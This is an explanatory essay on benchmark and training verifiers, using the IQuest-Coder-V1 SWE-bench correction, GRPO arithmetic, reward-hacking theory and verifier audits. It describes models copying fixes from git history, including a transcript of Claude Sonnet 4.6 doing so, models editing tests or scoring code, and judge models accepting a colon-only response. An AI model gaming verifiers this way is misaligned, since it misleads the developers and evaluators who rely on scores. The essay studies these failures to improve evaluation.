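# Do Benchmark Score Gains Show That the Verifier Is Sound?

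## What a verifier is, and what a higher score leaves undecided

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems. A system attempts the tasks, a verifier decides which answers are correct, and the score is the share of tasks with an accepted answer. The verifier may be a program, another AI model or a person. Verifiers are also used in training, where their verdicts serve as the model's reward. Scores can rise for several reasons, including faults in the verifier. Yet in both uses, people tend to conclude from higher scores that the system has improved and that the verifier can be trusted.

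The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 is a useful example because its makers reported two scores for it. IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, released the model on January 1, 2026 and reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to repair 500 bugs from real open-source projects. *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a blog review by aicybr, says the lab then reran the benchmark in its official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

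Each SWE-bench task gives the model a copy of a project from before its developers fixed a bug. The copies in IQuestLab's first run were out of date and still contained each project's later history in git, the system programmers use to record their changes. A single command lists that history, including the developers' fix. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly a quarter of the model's correct answers came from copying those fixes.

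A five-point difference matters near the top of a ranking. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's corrected score of 76.2 beside 80.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 77.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. At its original 81.4, the model, whose weights are freely available, would have ranked above all three. The correction reduced its solved tasks from 407 to 381, a loss of only 26, although about a hundred, a quarter of the 407, had involved copying. The model could probably have fixed many of those bugs without copying, but a rerun is a fresh sample, so the totals alone can't confirm this.

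The fault lay in the harness, the software that runs the system on the tasks and passes its output to the verifier, not in the tests. A copied repair is still correct, so a good test suite should pass it. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, built a stricter harness for such benchmarks. It deletes the project's history before the model starts, restores it only for scoring, and blocks network access except to approved package registries. The same model can get different scores on the same tests under the two harnesses.

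NIST, the US standards institute, had already noted this loophole in November 2025, when it reported that agents on SWE-bench Verified were finding later versions of the code in the git history. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes an example in a transcript, the record of what a system wrote and did during a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was working on a bug in the web framework Django. It searched the history, found the change that fixed the bug, and checked that its own copy did not yet contain it. Then it displayed the full change and wrote the same patch, including the explanatory comments.

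### Kinds of verifier

SWE-bench's verifier is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the repaired code and check whether it behaves as its developers wanted. According to Epoch AI, a research group that does its own runs of the benchmark, each task has two sets of tests, and a patch must pass both. Fail-to-pass tests fail because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the patch and should still pass after it.

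The word "Verified" in the benchmark's name refers to the tasks. Three developers from a group of 93 reviewed each task to check that its description was clear and its tests were appropriate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still puts the remaining error rate at 5–10%. The developers also reviewed the tasks before later systems had submitted patches, so they could not check the tests against those patches.

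Mathematics benchmarks mostly rely on an answer matcher, which extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the example that a matcher that compares text may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". For tasks carried out on a computer, a script can inspect the outcome. In Terminal-Bench, for example, a model must build software or configure a service in an isolated environment, and the result is then checked automatically. For answers without a key, developers use a judge model, which is a language model instructed to grade other models' answers, as in the medical benchmark HealthBench.

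A proof checker is the strictest kind of verifier. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has one that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. As Gupta and Joshi point out, the checker certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement expresses the problem someone had in mind.

People can be verifiers too. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, paid software maintainers to review patches written by AI models, with the original human solutions mixed in. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) The maintainers would have rejected many of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests. Maintainers require more of a patch than passing the tests, so anyone counting a verifier's errors first has to define a correct answer.

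### Soundness, completeness and the rates

A verifier can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). It is sound if it accepts no wrong answers, or almost none, no matter who or what produced them. It is complete if it accepts all correct answers, or almost all. Neither property implies the other. For example, a verifier that rejects every answer is sound but useless, because it also rejects the correct ones.

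Soundness covers every answer that anyone might submit, so no list of examples can fully establish it. What people can measure is a pair of rates on some particular collection of answers:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The false negative rate is 1 minus this.

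The difference TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, measures how well the verifier separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Measuring TPR, FPR or J requires an oracle, which is a trusted verifier, usually more expensive to run, that serves as the reference for the one being tested.

Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based answer matcher rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. If a system gets 40% of such problems right and these rates apply to its answers, the matcher would score it at 36% and the language model at 54%.

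Readers of benchmark results usually want to know what share of the passing answers are wrong. This share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, but it also depends on how often the system is right. With a verifier that has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, fewer than 1 in 100 passes are wrong if the system is right 90% of the time, but half are wrong if it is right 5% of the time. Doctors see the same effect when they screen for a rare disease with a quite accurate test and most of the positive results come from healthy people.

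Some false positives are accidents, and others are exploitable errors, which a system can learn to produce on purpose or through training. Reward hacking is getting a high score or reward without doing the task the score should measure. NIST cites METR's observation that some models modified the tests or the scoring code. NIST also holds that only the evaluator's intent matters for a measurement's validity, and that whether the model understood the rules is a separate issue.

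Solution contamination is a narrower problem, in which the system had access to the answer. This can happen during the test, as with IQuest-Coder-V1, or earlier, through training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes both flawed tests and leakage into training data.

Under these definitions, a copied repair is a correct answer, and the verifier that accepts it makes no error. But Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. The narrower definition is useful because it separates two faults that need different fixes: a git history that exposes the repair, as in IQuestLab's case, and a test suite that accepts broken patches.

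### Two inferences

People rely on two inferences from scores to verifiers, and they seldom write either of them out.

In the benchmark inference, people conclude that the verifier producing the scores works because newer systems score higher than older ones, roughly in the expected order. Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI labs use coding scores to promote new models and companies use them to choose which tools to buy. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail. SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure for 18 months, from its release in August 2024 until OpenAI retired it in February 2026. OpenAI still holds that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release.

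The inference has some basis, because a verifier that accepted answers at random would give every system the same score on average. If scores climb steadily, the verdicts must depend on something in the answers, but the gains don't show what. In the blog post *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 proposes that it is whatever offers the simplest way to improve the score. One of the post's examples is MMMU Pro, a benchmark meant to test the understanding of text and images together, on which a system can answer at least half of the questions correctly without the image. Even if the answer key is flawless and the matcher applies it without error, a gain on those questions would be little evidence of how well a system understands images.

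The training inference concerns a different verifier, the one that supplies the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model produces several answers to a problem, an automatic verifier rewards each answer with 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. Yang and colleagues trained IQuest-Coder-V1 partly this way. The reward depended on how many test cases the program passed for competition problems, and on whether the patch passed the test suite for software tasks, with an adjustment for efficiency.

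GRPO, a common algorithm, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If one of the accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.73. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

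After training, the developers run the model on benchmarks. If the scores have gone up, they conclude that the training verifier is good. Unlike the inference about benchmarks, this one involves two verifiers. The evidence comes from the benchmark's verifier, but the conclusion is about the training verifier, whose individual verdicts may never have been checked. If both are test suites with similar gaps, a model that learns to exploit those gaps in training can keep exploiting them on the benchmark. Some models have also gained on mathematics benchmarks even after training on random rewards.

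### The arithmetic of a score

Let p be the true success rate, the share of tasks on which the system's answer is correct. The verifier accepts a fraction TPR of those answers and a fraction FPR of the rest, so the score S is

S = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

This equation needs no assumption about how the errors arise, provided that all three quantities on the right refer to the answers the system actually gave. Gupta and Joshi give the same equation for the expected reward in training.

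A system with p = 0.40 gets 40 out of 100 tasks right. A verifier with TPR = 0.95 and FPR = 0.05 accepts 38 of those right answers and 3 of the 60 wrong ones. The score is 0.41, close to the true rate of 0.40, and about 7% of the passes are wrong.

Now a new version of the system scores 0.62. If the verifier's two rates have not moved, p must have risen to 0.633, and only about 3% of the passes are wrong. But the same 0.62 appears if p has stayed at 0.40 and the FPR has risen to 0.40. The verifier then accepts 38 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, and the wrong share of passes is 39%. Mixtures are possible as well, and so is a system that has become worse:

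| What changed | p | TPR | FPR | Score | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 7% |
| More correct answers | 0.633 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Some more correct answers, and more wrong ones accepted | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 23% |
| Only more wrong answers accepted | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 39% |
| Fewer correct answers, many more wrong ones accepted | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 54% |

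Checking the accepted answers can distinguish the last four rows, which the score alone cannot do because it is one number that depends on three unknowns. In a random sample of 30 passes, we would expect about 1 wrong answer if the gain came from more correct answers, and about 12 if it came entirely from a higher false positive rate. The check must use an oracle, or at least an independent verifier, meaning one built separately and not used for training or selection. Running the original verifier again would only repeat its verdicts.

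The TPR can also change. This has little effect in the example above, where even a perfect TPR would raise the old score only from 0.41 to 0.43, but it matters a lot when a verifier is far from complete. Gupta and Joshi report that on general-science questions, rule-based matchers accept on average only 35 to 58% of correct answers. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time, and the matcher accepts half of its correct answers and no wrong ones. The score is 0.30. If the system learns to write its answers in a format the matcher accepts, and the TPR rises to 0.90, the score rises to 0.54 even though the system gets no more answers right.

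The quantity p counts correct answers regardless of how the model got them. IQuest-Coder-V1's first score was inflated because p was inflated, so a perfectly sound verifier would have produced the same score. Answering image questions correctly without seeing the image also raises p. A rise in p therefore doesn't necessarily mean a rise in ability, even when the verifier's error rates are known exactly.

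Rearranging the formula gives S = FPR + J × p, which is the strongest argument for trusting gains. If the rates stay constant and J is positive, a higher score means more correct answers, even under a bad verifier. With the language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, raising p from 0.40 to 0.60 would raise the score from about 0.54 to 0.64. That improvement would be real, even though the verifier would be as unsound as before. But the argument only holds if the rates stay constant, and they often don't.

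### Why the false positive rate moves

The FPR is an average over the wrong answers that a particular system submits. If the system starts to submit different wrong answers, the FPR could climb from 0.05 to 0.40 even though nobody has changed the verifier.

Suppose that the verifier accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers and every wrong answer that uses a particular trick. The old version of the system never used the trick. The new version still fails on 60 tasks out of 100, but it uses the trick on 22 of them, and all 22 answers pass. Of the other 38 wrong answers, about 2 pass, at the same 5% rate as before. The verifier therefore accepts about 24 of the 60 wrong answers, an FPR of about 0.40. Gupta and Joshi mention a real trick of this sort, in which some judge models approve a response that consists only of a colon. An audit of the answers that systems ordinarily give would be unlikely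 to include such a response, and so would miss the error.

A verifier can also accept many wrong answers without being tricked. The survey cites one that judged solutions without a reference answer. As the models writing the solutions became stronger, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83. One plausible reason is that a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work. With an FPR of 0.83, J would be only 0.17 even if the verifier accepted every correct answer, and 10 more correct answers in 100 would raise the score by less than 2 points.

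Such weaknesses in a new benchmark can matter later even if current models do not exploit them, though people who point them out are often told otherwise. shash42 grants that dismissing them is reasonable for someone who cares only about how models perform at launch. But if the benchmark succeeds, developers will work to raise their scores, and both people and training algorithms tend to find the easiest way to do that. An FPR measured at launch applies to the answers models gave then, and the systems whose gains are in question are the most likely to answer differently.

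## Theory: why a gain does not establish soundness

The strict meaning of soundness comes from theoretical computer science. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true by answering its questions. The verifier has limited computing power but can toss coins, while the prover can be arbitrarily powerful and may lie. Such a system is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement with high probability. It is sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with a small probability.

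In a common classroom example, a prover claims to a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether they changed places. If the balls have the same colour, any prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. This bound follows from the verifier's procedure, so it can be established without studying the prover.

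A benchmark run samples answers from a single prover. If auditors collect 300 of a system's wrong answers and find that the verifier rejected them all, they can be about 95% confident that the verifier's false positive rate for that system is below 1%. That bound doesn't carry over to the next system, which is a different prover.

Repetition also works less well outside the ball game. The game uses a fresh coin each round, so its errors are independent, whereas most judge models may accept the same wrong answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined the verdicts of eight judge models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7%, the rate for a single call, to 53.4%. The same voting did help on GPQA,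 a set of hard science questions, where it cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

Training and repeated attempts are both searches for answers that the verifier accepts, and a search can find a false positive without any intent to deceive. It's fair to object that worst-case soundness is more than a benchmark needs, because its users care about the answers that real systems submit, and most of those systems are not trying to deceive anyone. This objection would settle the matter if the answers had nothing to do with the verifier, but these searches make the answers depend on it.

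### What a gain does to the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a gain on someone's belief that a verifier is sound:

odds after the gain = odds before × P(gain | sound) / P(gain | unsound)

Let q be the probability that the new system is better, and e the probability that a system that is no better still scores higher because the verifier accepts more of its wrong answers. If the verifier is sound, only a real improvement can produce a gain, so the probability of a gain is q. If the verifier is unsound, a system that is no better can also produce one, so the probability is q + (1 − q) × e. This can't be smaller than q, so in this simple model a gain is never evidence that the verifier is sound.

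With q = 0.7 and e = 0.3, the two probabilities are 0.70 and 0.79, so someone who thought soundness 50% likely should lower that only slightly, to 47%. With a surprising gain, say q = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.65, and the same person should go down to 32%. A surprisingly large gain is therefore a reason to check the verifier.

The model leaves out better formatting and copied answers, which can raise the score whether or not the verifier is sound. It also uses the same probability of real improvement, q, for sound and unsound verifiers. That is reasonable for a benchmark's verifier if nobody trained on its verdicts, but a training verifier affects how much the system improves. Suppose the probability of real improvement is 0.8 after training on sound rewards and 0.6 after training on unsound ones, and the benchmark has a 0.05 probability of showing a gain without real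 improvement (e = 0.05). The probabilities of a gain are then 0.81 and 0.62, and seeing one raises the probability that the training verifier is sound from 50% to 57%. A gain is therefore some evidence that the training verifier is sound, provided the benchmark has few exploitable errors.

By comparison, suppose someone checks 30 accepted answers and finds them all correct. If the alternative is a verifier for which 10% of accepted answers are wrong, that verifier would produce such a sample only 4% of the time, so belief in the better verifier rises from 50% to 96%. The conclusion still covers only answers like the ones in the sample.

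### How an unsound verifier can train a better model

Rewards can be wrong very often and still push a model in the right direction. Let truth be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns the reward with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so

E[reward | truth] = FPR + J × truth

For this identity, Gupta and Joshi assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on its wording or format. Averaging over all the model's answers to a problem gives the score formula again, FPR + J × p. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the FPR cancels. On average, a correct answer scores J × (1 − p) above the mean and a wrong one J × p below it.

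A verifier that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones has J = 0.2. If the model is right a quarter of the time, correct answers earn on average 0.15 more than the mean reward, and wrong ones earn 0.05 less. With a perfect verifier these differences would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the noisy verifier gives a training signal in the same direction at a fifth of the strength. In a typical group of eight answers, two are right, and the verifier accepts on average 1.2 right answers and 2.4 wrong ones. Two thirds of the rewarded answers are wrong, but the model still improves over many groups because each correct answer is more likely to be rewarded than each wrong one.

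Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation of motion for GRPO from this. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, it is

dp/dt = η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above 0, accuracy climbs towards 100%. At 0 there is no systematic movement, and below 0 the model unlearns. A smaller J mainly costs time: at J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. The same pattern appeared when Rad and colleagues trained a model on artificially flipped verdicts.

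If these assumptions hold, a real gain after training is evidence that J was above 0. But soundness requires an FPR near 0, and the verifier in the example has an FPR of 0.40.

The equation assumes pass-or-fail rewards, small updates on newly sampled answers, and a model that already solves the problem sometimes, since at p = 0 there are no correct answers to reinforce. Many training setups also add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. Accuracy then levels off below 100%, and it stays closer to its starting value when the signal is weak.

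The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the question and the answer, and points out that the FPR can then change during training as the model learns to trigger such errors. The verifier in the earlier example has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, except that it always accepts answers containing a certain trick. If only one wrong answer in a thousand contains the trick, J starts at 0.90, which looks excellent. But an answer with the trick has an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.95 for a correct answer. Once the model produces the trick often enough to learn from it, training favours the trick over solving the problem.

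### Trying until the verifier accepts

Selection can produce the same kind of inflation without any training. Imagine a verifier that accepts every correct answer and only 1% of wrong ones, and a system that sees the verdicts and keeps trying until one of its answers passes. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the share of accepted answers that are right:

right share of passes = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

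The denominator is the chance that a single attempt passes, and 1 divided by it is the average number of attempts needed.

| Attempts the system solves | Score with one attempt | Average attempts until accepted | Score with unlimited attempts | Passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 2 | 100% | 99% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 34 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91 | 100% | 9% |
| 0% | 1.0% | 100 | 100% | 0% |

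The verifier is the same in every row, with a J of 0.99. A system that can't solve the task at all still gets full marks if it can keep trying for long enough.

Limiting the number of attempts reduces this effect but does not remove it. Iyengar derives an exact formula for N attempts: the chance of ending with a correct answer is the share of passing answers that are correct, multiplied by the chance that at least one attempt passes. For the system that solves 0.1% of attempts, going from one attempt to 100 raises the score from 1.1% to 67%, while the share of tasks it gets right rises from 0.1% to 6%. The system does improve, but the score greatly exaggerates the improvement. Few benchmarks let a system see whether its attempts passed, but a developer who runs many versions and reports the best one is selecting in the same way, to a milder degree.

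Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites as the oracle. In one task, the program must return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the larger suites if they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, several of the weaker models could not match the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

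More attempts can also make results worse if wrong answers are harmful enough. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program that passed at four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted. Easy tasks pass within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a larger share of the passing programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues could not have seen this if they had used the original tests both to select programs and to score them.

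Iyengar's measurements on HumanEval seem to point the other way. Across 17 models, the FPR rose with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passes that were wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 85%. With those FPRs, and a verifier that accepts all correct answers, 22% of the weak model's passes are wrong but only 5% of the strong model's. The strong model gives far fewer wrong answers, though the verifier accepts a larger share of them. The argument that a higher score must mean more correct answers relied on constant error rates, but the FPR varied widely on these tests.

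Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, so users can raise the score they require in the hope of letting fewer wrong answers through. Dorner and colleagues show that as this threshold rises, accuracy approaches a limit set by how much more likely correct answers are than wrong ones to clear the strictest thresholds. If a system is right 10% of the time and its correct answers are 9 times as likely as its wrong ones to clear those thresholds, accuracy levels off at 50%. To reach 90%, they would have to be 81 times as likely.

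Early progress doesn't reveal this limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracy curve is observed up to a given budget, accuracy could eventually fall to zero or become perfect, depending on the verifier. If the verifier's ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR across thresholds, is concave, as is commonly assumed, accuracy can't fall to zero, but it may still either stall where it is or become perfect. In their experiments on grade-school math problems, a small and a large judge model gave the same accuracy with few samples but clearly different accuracy with many.

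Dorner and colleagues also apply their selection result to training. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty, the best possible model behaves exactly like the original one retrying until the verifier accepts. A model that starts at 2% correct would end at 67%, with a perfect reward. With the same TPR and FPR, the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts that accuracy approaches 100%. The results differ because Rad and colleagues draw a fresh error each time, so no wrong answer is rewarded reliably. Dorner and colleagues use a fixed verifier that accepts the same wrong answers every time, and training rewards those as much as correct ones. Test suites and answer matchers normally give the same answer the same verdict, so the result from Dorner and colleagues is the better guide for them.

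### When optimising a proxy goes wrong

Reinforcement learning researchers worked on this problem before language models were trained on verifiable rewards. They call the quantity a system optimises a proxy, to distinguish it from the true reward that people care about. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a proxy as hackable if it ranks one way of behaving above another while the true reward ranks them in the opposite order.

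Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much. If the proxy also rewards the bedroom, it is no longer hackable, because a higher proxy score never comes with fewer clean rooms.

Such safe simplifications are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system may choose its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that never distinguish between behaviours and those that rank all behaviours exactly as the true reward does. One proof mixes the best and worst behaviours by tossing a biased coin. Varying the bias gives a range of mixtures from worst to best. Any other behaviour matches one mixture by true reward and one by proxy. If these two mixtures differ, the true reward and the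 proxy disagree about how that behaviour compares with a mixture halfway between them, so the proxy is hackable. With a finite list of behaviours, useful unhackable proxies do exist, provided the behaviours do not all lie on a single line when described by how often each visits each state and takes each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies this corrected condition.

A single false positive is enough to make a verifier hackable. Suppose a system gives a correct, accepted answer half the time and a rejected wrong answer otherwise, so it scores 50%. If it switches to always giving the one wrong answer that passes, its score rises to 100% even though none of its answers are correct. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers but rejects some correct ones is also hackable, because a system could raise its score by giving fewer correct answers overall but more in a format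 that passes. In that case, the score still can't exceed the true success rate.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy need not be hacked in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a milder definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy is hacked only if it correlates with the true reward for some reference system and optimising it makes the true reward lower than that system's. The model that went from 2% to 67% correct would not count as hacked under this definition, even though a third of its passes are wrong.

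Early success gives little protection against later failure. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which proxy and true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They warn that such early gains could lead people to trust the proxy. The classic example for language models is from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who in 2022 optimised against reward models trained to imitate a larger one, which stood in for the true reward. The larger model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

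For answers that are simply right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues prove that picking the top-scoring answer from a larger sample can lower accuracy only if the verifier's ROC curve is not concave. Roughly, this means that some answers with very high scores are less likely to be correct than answers with lower ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports a related problem in practice. Using verifiers to steer the search for solutions worked better than plain repeated sampling with few samples, but worse with many.

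### Developers who know what will be tested

A gain can also mislead when the verifier makes no errors. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models benchmarking as a game in which an evaluator announces a scoring rule and a developer chooses a model to do well under it. The evaluator wants good performance on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. In this game, developers really improve on whatever the benchmark measures but have no reason to improve on anything else, so no fixed, published benchmark can guarantee the best outcome for society.

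Keeping the test secret helps. If the evaluator draws one task at random, the developer's best strategy is to train for every task that might come up, weighting each by how likely it seems. The closer the developer's guesses are to what society needs, the smaller the loss. Secrecy helps even with tasks the evaluator has never heard of, as long as the developer thinks they might be on the test.

A score based on one task is very noisy, though. Using k tasks cuts the variance to roughly 1/k of that, but also reveals k tasks per round. In one version of the model, the bound on society's loss grows with m / (m + F), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the number of tasks that exist. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed each round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds of task to recover,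 because developers can still learn what to specialise in from new questions of the old kinds.

### What an oracle can add to a gain

A gain becomes informative about the verifier when an oracle records it too. Suppose a system keeps only the answers that the verifier accepts, and an oracle checks samples of its answers from before and after this selection. The formula for the right share of passes can be rearranged into odds:

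(odds of being right after selection) / (odds before) = TPR / FPR

If selection raised the share of correct answers, as measured by the oracle, from 20% to 50%, the odds went from 1:4 to 1:1, so the verifier is four times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. Any ratio above 1 means that the verifier's decisions carried some signal about correctness on those answers. But a verifier with a ratio of 4 can still be far from sound. For example, it could have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, and so accept 20% of wrong answers.

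An oracle can confirm after training that the model improved, but the verifier might not have caused the improvement, because some models gain even from random rewards. A control run whose rewards ignore correctness would help show whether it did. The result applies only to the system that produced the answers, and Iyengar concludes that the verifier must be measured again whenever that system changes.

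## Audits that re-grade the answers a verifier accepted

To audit a verifier, researchers take answers it has already graded, grade them again with an oracle, and count how often the two grades differ. The oracle may be a larger test suite, a panel of experts or, less convincingly, another language model.

### What a sample can establish

In the simplest design, auditors draw some accepted answers and some rejected ones at random. Re-grading them yields a, the wrong share of passes, and b, the share of rejected answers that were in fact correct. Converting these into the FPR and the TPR also requires the score S:

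FPR = S × a / (S × a + (1 − S) × (1 − b))

TPR = S × (1 − a) / (S × (1 − a) + (1 − S) × b)

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) carried out a small audit of this kind in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They removed one hypothesis from each of several thousand undergraduate theorems, which often makes a theorem false, and trained a small language model to propose counterexamples. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate Python program for each statement to check the proposed counterexamples. One of the researchers then judged 177 of them independently of these programs. The researcher judged 99 of the 101 accepted counterexamples valid and 74 of the 76 rejected ones invalid.

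Zouak and colleagues call the 2 errors in 101 passes a false-accept rate of 2.0%, but this is the share of passes that were wrong, not the false-positive rate (FPR). The FPR happens to be 2.0% as well because their best models passed on about half the problems. At a 90% pass rate with the same a and b, the FPR would be about 15%, because there would be far fewer wrong answers for the verifier to reject.

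One of the two invalid witnesses that passed satisfied the remaining hypotheses without refuting the conclusion. Zouak and colleagues write that they traced no error to a faulty program, but a program's acceptance of such a witness is still a false positive. One of the two wrong rejections occurred because the instructions gave the model the wrong name for a Python object. The other occurred because the statement was still true without the missing hypothesis, so no counterexample existed.

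An audit that finds no errors gives an upper bound on the true error rate, r. The chance that n independent checks all come out clean is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3/n, or 10% for thirty clean checks. Two errors raise the bound to about 6.3/n, so up to 6% of the passes in the witness audit could be wrong.

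The bound applies only to answers like those in the sample. The witness audit was well designed in this respect, because 146 of the 177 witnesses came from models that Zouak and colleagues had trained on this verifier's rewards. If training had taught those models a common trick, the sample would probably have contained it. The bound also assumes that the checks are independent. Thirty answers to the same task all face the same tests, so checking them gives little evidence about the tests for other tasks.

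### Stronger tests for code

For code, an obvious oracle is a better test suite. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presents one for HumanEval, a set of 164 problems, that raises the average number of tests per problem from fewer than 10 to 764. The paper's tool, EvalPlus, prompts ChatGPT for difficult inputs and then varies them automatically, for example by removing an item from a list. It runs each program on these inputs and compares the output with that of the reference solution.

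Liu and colleagues added tests to HumanEval and used them to evaluate 26 models. In one problem, a program has to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't keep the order, and the original tests didn't catch the mistake. With the new tests, the largest drop in pass rates was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. The ranking also changed, with two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT now beating it. Liu and colleagues also found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

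SWE-bench's tests come from real projects, but the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's test files on the patches from three coding agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

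They then looked for wrong patches that even the full set of tests missed. Their tool, PatchDiff, has a language model write tests that pass with the developers' patch and fail with the agent's, or the reverse. It found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' patches. Bug reports leave many details open, so a difference is not necessarily a mistake. They therefore inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong and that the agents' scores are a little over 6 points too high.

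One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that sometimes raised an error about "imaginary coordinates" when creating a point that had none. The developers repaired the faulty check, but the agent's patch switched it off in the mode where the error occurred, so points that did have imaginary coordinates were accepted. A reviewer has to read several functions to see this, and has to start again when another agent submits a slightly different patch. Wang and colleagues argue for generating tests mainly because a test that exposes the mistake can be added to the suite and reused.

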